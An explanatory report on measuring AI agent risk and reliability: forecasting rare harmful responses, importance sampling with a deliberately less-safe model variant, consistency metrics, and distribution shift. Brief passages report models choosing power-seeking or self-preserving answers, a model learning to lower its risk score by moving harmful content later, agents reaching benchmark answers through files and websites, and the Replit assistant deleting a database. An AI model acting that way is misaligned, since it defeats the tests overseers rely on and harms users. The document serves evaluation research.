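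In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the model's probability of producing one fixed sentence, or a key word in it. Researchers can calculate this from the model's word probabilities without generating any responses, but it leaves out responses that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and counted those that contained the key word. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. However, the probabilities were much larger than in the other tests, which leaves less room for errors of many powers of ten, and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries.

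Jones and colleagues also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecast of the worst prompt's probability of producing such an answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, both errors were larger and the gap between them was smaller, at 14 points against 18. They acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

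The direction of an error matters as well as its size. In the misuse tests, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%. A retailer worried about leaked addresses would rather have a forecast that is too high than one that is too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this preference can change which method is best. They estimated how often random inputs make small language models produce a particular word, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method mostly performed best when errors in both directions were penalized about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could perform best when underestimates were penalized far more. Schwarzer and Niekum object to treating overestimation as a safety margin, because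 its size varies with the test and the model. They would prefer an accurate forecast with an explicit margin added.

### Measuring small probabilities at lower cost

The example assumed the retailer could calculate failure probabilities as low as one in a million. Estimating these by ordinary sampling would take millions of responses to each request. A sample of 500 responses has only about a 5% chance of containing at least one failure even when the failure probability is one in 10,000.

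Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with importance sampling. They make a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it refuses less often. They sample responses from this version and correct for the change. If the original model gives response *xᵢ* with probability *p*(*xᵢ*) and the altered model with probability *q*(*xᵢ*), the estimate from *k* responses is

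(1/*k*) × sum over responses of [*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose 50 of 500 responses are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each counts as one thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000.

The altered model has to be unsafe enough to fail often but similar enough to the original to fail in the same ways. If it differs too much, a few responses with very large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit the difference by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by having the original model finish a response that the altered one began. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

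The estimates that take less compute also showed that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to an exact wording, and a low value for one version of a request is poor evidence about how the model will respond when the next customer words it differently.

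To forecast risk on unseen queries, they randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of test queries with a probability of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ.

The forecasts closely matched the results in the deployment set, but this task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and because the method uses the test distribution unchanged, it assigns zero probability to any risk above the highest in the test. The split also made nearly every "unseen" query a rewording of a request in the test, because each request had 25 rewordings and the chance that all of them landed in the deployment set was about one in 7,500.

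Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues, but they did not test the combination. It would replace the fixed sentence with a judgement of whether the whole response is harmful. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which a retailer that rents a model from its developer doesn't have. They tried it only on single responses from small models that don't reason before answering. For an agent that exchanges several messages with a customer, testers would also have to simulate the customer's replies.

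### When the test has not reached the tail

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail method on newer models and found it less dependable. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was about 60 times too low.

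Jones and colleagues identify noise in the ten highest scores as one possible cause of forecast error. This noise usually makes the forecast too high, which may explain why they overestimated more often than not. Another possible cause is that the tail may not be straight. If scores rise faster than the line as queries become rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. A test can't rule out a bend beyond its own highest scores. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. They argue that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but their experiments did not check whether the line stays straight over the several additional powers of ten.

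The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the tail straighter. On the toxic prompts, a small amount of this training cut the squared error of the forecast for one model by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by moving harmful content later in its response, so testers should also check the model with measures that the training didn't use.

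These forecasts all assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Developers can draw test queries from past usage, as in deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model. Jones and colleagues point out that this doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model, or users who find new uses for it. Matching the two sets of queries on average isn't enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in the tail, because the queries that differ are too rare to affect an average.

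Some knowledge of the tail itself would help. If the retailer knew that requests at each high level of risk were at most ten times as common in deployment as in its test, it could forecast for 500,000 requests instead of 50,000, and the worst-query risk for a month would be 4.6% instead of 1%. However, the factor of ten would be difficult to justify.

Even with the same source, a small test can miss a rare kind of request entirely. If such requests make up a share *ε* of the total, the chance that *m* test queries include none of them while *N* deployment queries include at least one is

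(1 − *ε*)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴺ].

The agent described earlier leaks an address only when two customers have the same name. If this situation arises in one request in 5,000, a test of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of missing it, while a month of 50,000 requests would contain about ten cases. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary requests and contain no information about the dangerous kind, even if they lay on a perfect line. The retailer would need to test about 15,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous request, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure limit.

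## Why average accuracy does not give consistent performance

Even if repeated runs add little to the precision of a score, they show what happens when a customer brings the same request twice.

### Two agents that score 90%

Let agent A be the one that always solves the same 180 of the retailer's 200 tasks, and agent B the one with a 90% chance on every task. Two measures separate them. If *p* is the probability that an agent solves a given task, and its attempts are independent, then

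pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

pass^k = average over tasks of *p*ᵏ.

Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. Rabanser and colleagues add a third measure, outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability that the agent solves a given task. The squared term is 1 for a task the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task it solves half the time.

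| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | nearly 1 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

These two agents are the extremes. Any agent with an average accuracy of 90% has a pass^8 between 0.43 and 0.90, and the average doesn't indicate where in that range it lies.

Agent B suits work in which someone can try again and recognise a success. A programmer with good automated tests can have it write a function eight times and keep a version that passes. The retailer can't do this with refunds, because the first attempt pays out the money. Agent A is better for unattended work if the retailer can find out what the 20 failed tasks have in common and send such requests to its staff. If the retailer can't, agent A will never help those customers, however often they write, while agent B would solve 99% of requests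 within two attempts.

The average is still the right figure for some purposes. Both agents would fail to solve about 5,000 of 50,000 monthly requests on the first attempt. Both also have a 43% chance of solving eight unrelated requests in a row, if the requests are a random sample of the tasks. Their performance differs only when the same kind of request is repeated.

A large gap between average accuracy and pass@k means that an agent can solve tasks that it doesn't solve consistently. Developers may hope to close that gap by training the agent to repeat its successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k describes only the current agent and doesn't predict or limit what it could achieve after training.

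### Estimating consistency from a few runs

Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *n* runs, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The formulas consider every possible group of *k* runs and count the share with at least one success, or with nothing but successes.

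Unbiased estimates of pass^*k* are right on average, but a single one can be far off when *k* is close to the number of runs, *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulation, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate were 80%, pass^8 would be 17%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with seven it would have been zero. The interpretation also holds only if all eight users give the agent the same task.

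Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* gives a less erratic estimate of pass^k, but one that is too high on average. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this with five runs per task. If an agent solves a task half the time, this method's estimate of pass^5 averages 11%, while the true value is 3%. The method also leaves out runs that ended because the sandbox failed or credit ran out, in order to measure the agent and not the harness. The retailer would want to count such runs separately instead of dropping them, since a customer whose request fails for lack of credit is no better off than one whose request fails because of the agent.

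*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solved in every run, in some runs and in none. Over five runs, agent A would solve 180 tasks every time and fail 20 every time. Agent B would solve about 118 every time and 82 some of the time, and would almost certainly fail none every time. Five runs are therefore enough to tell the two agents apart, but not to show that an agent solves a particular task reliably, because agent B has a 59% chance of solving any given task in all five runs.

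Real agents mix the two patterns. The AI company Sierra included repeated runs in τ-bench, its 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. The best early agents solved fewer than half the tasks in a single run, and about 25% when they had to succeed in all eight runs. If the agents had been equally likely to solve every task, the second figure would have been below 0.4%, so they must have solved some tasks almost every time.

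The pattern also varies by the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at multi-stage data analyses, some of which required them to stop or change course. On tasks that required stopping, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it either solved a task all three times or failed it all three times. On tasks that required a change of course, 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts, and *DMAIC-Bench* reports that the same failures recurred on each attempt. Retrying would do little to fix such failures.

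### Errors over many steps

An agent's inconsistency does more damage when a task takes many steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*, the steps are independent and nothing corrects an error, the agent completes the task with probability *s*ⁿ. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it would have to make no more than about one error in 950 steps.

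Agents can notice and correct some of their errors, though. For example, an agent might look up an order a second time and discover that it had opened the wrong one. If it corrects nine out of ten errors before they do damage, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes 90% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Correction works only while the error is reversible, and the agent can't take back an email that gave an address to the wrong customer.

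Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose the agent still errs on 1% of steps overall, but all of its errors fall in the one task in ten whose instructions it has misunderstood. It completes the other nine without a mistake, so its success rate is 90% even if it never corrects an error. Clustering raises the success rate here because many of the errors fall in tasks that would have failed anyway.

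Other patterns make long tasks harder than results on short tasks would indicate. For example, an agent's error rate might start at 0.01% and rise by 0.01 percentage points with each step as its notes fill up with small inaccuracies. A tester who observed only ten-step tasks and assumed a constant error rate would forecast 95% success over 100 steps, when the true figure would be 60%.

Nobody has established which of these patterns is typical. Rabanser and colleagues list two open questions: how errors grow over long tasks, and what happens when an agent's memory and files gradually stop matching the facts. They mention that Microsoft's Bing Chat became erratic in long conversations in 2023, after which Microsoft limited their length. A per-step error rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing on full-length tasks.

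### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four parts (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and defined twelve measures for them, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Besides the outcome measure described above, consistency includes three measures of how the agent works. The first compares how often the agent used each type of action in each pair of runs, and the second compares the order of the actions. The order would matter to the retailer if the agent sometimes opened a customer's account before checking who was asking. The third is *e* to the power of minus the average relative variation in cost, time and similar resources, so more variation gives a lower score.

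Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with ordinary accuracy:

robustness = the smaller of (accuracy under the change/ordinary accuracy) and 1.

The changes are technical faults, different data formats and rephrased instructions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a proposal from another group, also combines repeated runs with rephrased requests and failing tools.

Predictability depends on the confidence that an agent states after each task. Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate: tasks on which the agent reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can be perfect on the first and useless on the second. If the retailer's agent reported 90% confidence on every request, it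 would be perfectly calibrated, but the retailer would have no idea which requests to check. Staff who could review 5,000 of the month's 50,000 requests would find about 500 of the 5,000 failures by picking at random. With perfect discrimination they would find all 5,000. The third measure, based on the Brier score, reflects both qualities:

1 − average of (stated confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

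The safety score takes into account how often an agent breaks a rule and how badly:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only the worst one in each task counts. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. Safety is reported separately.

The paper describes its measures as independent of accuracy, but this is only partly true of outcome consistency. If *m* is an agent's average accuracy, its outcome consistency equals

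(2*m* − 1)² + 4 × (variance of *p* between tasks).

An agent with 50% accuracy can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0 to 1, but an agent with 90% accuracy has a consistency of at least 0.64. Very weak agents also score well, because failing every time counts as consistent. Measuring consistency over a small number of runs overestimates it, on average, for every agent that isn't perfectly consistent. With five runs, agent B would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

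The study covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after tasks with faulty answer keys were removed. Each agent ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. To test how the agents responded to faults, the researchers made each tool call fail with a probability of 0.2.

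### What the 15 models scored

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Across the 15 agents, accuracy averaged over both benchmarks ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87.

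Part of this contrast comes from the scale, because the least accurate agent already scored 0.80 on outcome consistency and 0.92 on robustness, which left little room for improvement. Measured by shortfall from a perfect score, the least reliable agent fell short on reliability by 2.4 times as much as the most reliable one, and it failed 3.3 times as many tasks. Reliability still improved less than accuracy on this measure, but the gap is much smaller than when we compare the ranges of scores.

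The table shows results on the τ-bench tasks for an older and a newer model from each of two developers. The GPT figures are from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the Gemini figures are from its *Provider* listing for Google.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to paraphrase | Tasks without a violation |
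| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 94% |

With only 26 tasks, the standard error of an accuracy of 80% can be as high as 8 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

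Outcome consistency is easier to interpret when converted to the number of tasks with mixed results. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. GPT-5.5's 0.83 therefore implies that it got mixed results on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks. Its score in Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA was 0.60, which implies mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the tasks. A model that is fairly consistent in a closed booking system can therefore be quite inconsistent on the open web.

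Averaged over both benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. An earlier version of the study gave much lower figures because its formula mistakenly counted every task with mixed results as zero. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

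When the researchers injected technical faults, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, averaged over both benchmarks. However, the test was fairly mild because most faults were temporary. Each call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published procedure, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore failed permanently. An agent that made ten calls would face a permanent failure in only about a fifth of its runs.

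Rephrased instructions were a bigger problem, with agents keeping between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. Most recent models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the freedom GAIA gives an agent, since a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different search, while a booking system allows few valid actions. For the retailer, a test with neatly written requests could overstate how well the agent will serve customers who type on their phones.

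Calibration has improved considerably, particularly in Claude models, but discrimination has not improved consistently. It rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, but fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for the much more accurate Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matched its overall success rate more closely but was less useful for identifying the tasks it had failed. Accurate models also fail fewer tasks, which makes discrimination harder to measure on a small benchmark.

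Recent models generally broke fewer rules on τ-bench, although GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.2. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. GPT-5.5 had violations in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, which gives a safety score of 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. But for the average to be 0.6, at least a fifth of the tasks with violations must have included one of the highest severity, and the score of 0.96 does not show this.

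### Limits of the measures

The study acknowledges that its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that it tried only one harness on each. Another harness could produce a different profile. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what counts as a violation and how severe it is. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may also have made them look more consistent than they would be at the settings developers choose for accuracy.

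Combining the measures into an overall score also requires judgement. In Princeton's *Agent* profiles on GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.61 for consistency and 0.80 for predictability, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.72 and 0.71. Their overall scores are nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.78, but a buyer who needs the same answer every time should choose Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one who needs warnings of failure should choose GPT-5.5. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the same measures but keeps them separate, and proposes that assessors set a minimum for each before testing begins.

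A more basic objection is that separate measures become redundant once agents are accurate enough. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and can state full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work at an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They also concede that, although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't think progress will stay linear, because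 they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

The objection is stronger for consistency than for the other dimensions. At 99% accuracy, pass^8 must be between 0.92 and 0.99, so measuring consistency over eight repetitions separately would add little. But the retailer would still have 500 failures a month, and it would matter a lot whether they were unanswered questions or payments to strangers, and whether the agent had flagged them.

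All twelve measures are benchmark results, so they depend on test conditions, as accuracy does. While preparing the final version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file and on public websites, and they had to block these routes. The scores also don't measure how often agents fail in use. Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The researchers explain that they can't yet apply this definition to agents because there is no agreed definition of failure, no fixed mix of requests and no stable set of operating conditions.

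They argue that their measures could have given warning of past incidents. For example, they link the Replit assistant's deletion of a database to the severity measure, and the New York chatbot's wrong legal advice to calibration. But they made these links when it was already clear what had gone wrong. To find out whether the measures predict failures, researchers would have to score many systems before release and then count how often each one failed in use, including those with good scores.

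## When real tasks differ from test tasks

The earlier calculations mostly assumed that customers send the same kinds of requests that the benchmark contains, in the same proportions. If they don't, even a precise and repeatable score can give a badly wrong forecast. The size of the error depends on how the requests differ, and some differences are much easier to correct for than others.

### Changes in the mix and changes in the right answer

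Statisticians describe a collection of cases by how often each combination of a case *x* and its correct outcome *y* occurs. This probability is a product,

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*),

where *P*(*x*) is how often the case occurs and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the right outcome for it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define a distribution shift as a difference in *P*(*x*, *y*) between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. The definition works equally well for a benchmark and a deployment, and the difference can come from either part of the product.

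In December, the retailer gets far more questions about late parcels, but the right answer to each question is the same as in June. Suppose the shop also extends its refund period from 30 days to 60 for Christmas. The customer with the 40-day-old kettle now qualifies for a refund, but an agent that still applies the old policy will refuse it. Rerunning the 200 benchmark tasks wouldn't reveal this mistake. The agent would still score 90%, because the answer key is also based on the old policy.

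The retailer can notice a change in the mix just by sorting some incoming requests by type, but noticing a change in the right answers takes someone who knows what they are now. Yu and colleagues stress that no model can handle every shift, so any claim about performance on new data has to assume a particular kind and size of shift.

### Correcting a score for a different mix

Suppose 80% of the benchmark tasks are simple, such as a question about one order, and 20% are complex, such as a complaint that involves several orders and two policies. The agent solves 98% of the simple tasks and 58% of the complex ones, which gives the familiar score:

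0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90.

After launch, the retailer finds that half of its customers' requests are complex. It can correct the forecast by reweighting, which combines the success rates from the test with the shares from deployment:

forecast success = sum over types of (share of deployment requests × success rate in the test).

The result is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.58, or 78%. The agent would leave 11,000 of 50,000 monthly requests unsolved instead of 5,000, even though it is no worse at either type of task.

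Reweighting works if every type of request in deployment also appears in the test, and if the agent's success rate within each type is the same in both. When a type is missing from the test, its success rate is unknown. If 5% of customers send a photo of a damaged parcel and no benchmark task includes a photo, the overall success rate is uncertain by 5 percentage points, no matter how many other tasks the retailer runs.

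The correction also makes the forecast less precise. Only 40 of the 200 tasks are complex, and they now count for half the result, so the margin of error grows from about 4 points to about 8. A retailer that expects many complex requests should test more of them from the start, even if they are rare in the benchmark it copied.

Now suppose that the agent solves only 40% of the complex requests in deployment. The true success rate is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 69%, and the reweighted forecast of 78% is too high. The total error of the original score has two parts:

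deployment success − score = sum of (change in share × success in the test) + sum of (share in deployment × change in success).

Of the 21 lost points, 12 come from the change in the mix of requests and 9 from the agent's lower success rate on complex requests. The retailer can calculate the first loss before launch if it knows what mix of requests its customers will send. To calculate the second, it has to check how the agent does on real complex requests, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

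Success within a type often changes because the type was too broad. If the benchmark's complex tasks involve two orders and the customers' involve five, dividing the tasks into narrower types would turn the apparent change in success into a change in the mix of types, which reweighting can handle. But dividing 200 tasks into 20 types leaves about ten tasks for each. At a success rate of 90%, the standard error for one type would be over 9 percentage points, and some types might have no tasks. No division would help with the new refund policy, because it changes the right answer to the same request.

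### When better test scores predict better results elsewhere

Even if a retailer can't reweight, the agent with the best score may still be the best in use. Research on image recognition gives this some support.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took new images from the same sources and had people select and label them by the original procedures. All the models they tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Yet the order of the models barely changed. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72% but only from first place to third, and AlexNet, a much older model, stayed in 64th place. A model's new accuracy was close to a simple function of its old accuracy:

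CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

Recht and colleagues conclude that scores dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test. Small choices about which images to keep had therefore moved the scores by more than ten points, even though the researchers were trying to keep the test the same. Random sampling can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 new images it would move a score by about one point at most. A decade of tuning models to the old test images is also an unlikely cause, because it should have hurt the later models most, and they lost fewer points than the earlier ones. That evidence doesn't rule out inflated scores for language models, which may have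 been trained on the test questions.

Two years later, in *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general the pattern was (this is not the Miller who wrote about error bars). They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data.

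| Original data | Shifted data | Models | *R*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated objects | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photos | Photos from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
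| Wildlife photos | Photos from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

*R*² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for. The line is straightest on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so differences near 100% are stretched. If Φ⁻¹ stands for this conversion, the pattern is

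Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + *b*.

Longer training, more training data or different settings usually moved a model along the line without moving it off.

Miller and colleagues derive such a line in a simple mathematical model. Two classes of data form round, bell-shaped clouds, and the shift moves their centres and changes their width. A classifier with a flat boundary between the classes then falls close to the line, and it falls closer when the data has more dimensions. The proof requires the shift's direction to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose a shift that breaks the pattern. In the retailer's case, the adversary would be a fraudster who keeps rewording a refund claim until the agent accepts it.

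### Why a stable ranking does not supply a failure rate

AI systems can keep the same ranking in use as in a test even if their success rates fall sharply. Three agents that score 80%, 85% and 90% in a test could solve 79%, 84% and 89% of requests in use, or 40%, 50% and 60%. The order is the same in both cases, but a retailer might accept the first outcome and close the service after the second.

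The figures from Recht and colleagues look quite different when we convert accuracy into errors.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Errors, original test | Errors, new test | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 times |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 times |
| VGG-15 | 7.0% | 15.1% | 2.2 times |
| Random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 times |

The best model lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, which Recht and colleagues count as greater robustness, but its error rate grew by the largest factor. A buyer who had planned for its 1.6% error rate would have underestimated errors by a larger factor than one who had planned for a weaker model's 14.4%.

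A straight line on the probit scale can produce the same effect. Suppose deployment lowers every agent's position on that scale by half a unit (*a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5). An agent that fails 10% of test tasks would fail 22% of requests in use, about twice the rate. A test failure rate of 1% would become 3.4%, and one in 10,000 would become about one in 1,600, more than six times the rate. No one has shown that the line extends to such rare failures. If it does, predicting failure rates to within a fixed factor becomes harder as systems improve.

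The retailer could turn a score into a failure rate if it knew *a* and *b*. To estimate them, it would need several earlier agents that it had both tested and measured in use. The estimates would apply to the new agent only if it followed the same line as the earlier ones, and it may not. In the wildlife data, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch.

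### When the line bends or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found shifts in which accuracy on familiar data had no clear linear relationship with accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images, the test images come from a hospital that was not in the training data and has its own staining and imaging methods. Among models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted images, the linear fit was excellent for fog (0.99) but poor for random noise (0.44). When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, the fit rose to 0.93. Both kinds of noise would look like poor picture quality to a buyer, who would have no obvious reason to expect such different results.

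The line can also slope downward, so that models with better test scores do worse elsewhere. Teney, Lin and colleagues found such reversals in several real datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one cause. They labelled handwritten digits as low or high, made some of the labels wrong, and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained networks until they had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on digits coloured like the training set and on digits where colour was a weaker clue. Accuracy on the two tests rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, networks that did better on the first test did worse on the second.

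Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 models on satellite images, some of them with labels corrupted at a rate of 0.5. The reversal appeared among the models that had memorised the corrupted labels. When training stopped before the models had memorised everything, the usual upward slope returned but was weaker. More data didn't help, because it included more wrong labels to memorise. A corruption rate of 0.5 is extreme, and misleading clues without wrong labels weren't enough to cause the reversal. The experiments show that the reversal can happen under known conditions, which a buyer could ask a developer about, but they don't show that it is common.

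Colour in this experiment is a spurious correlation, a clue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube will score well on such images but miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

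Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks with a clean upward line can't reveal this problem. If a shift really lowered the accuracy of models that use misleading clues, the models that exploited those clues best would lose the most, and the line would disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the line. In the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. If the retailer's customer requests differ from its test tasks only in ways like those in the benchmarks, the best-scoring agent is still a sensible choice. But the line isn't evidence that the agent will still perform well when a misleading clue stops working.

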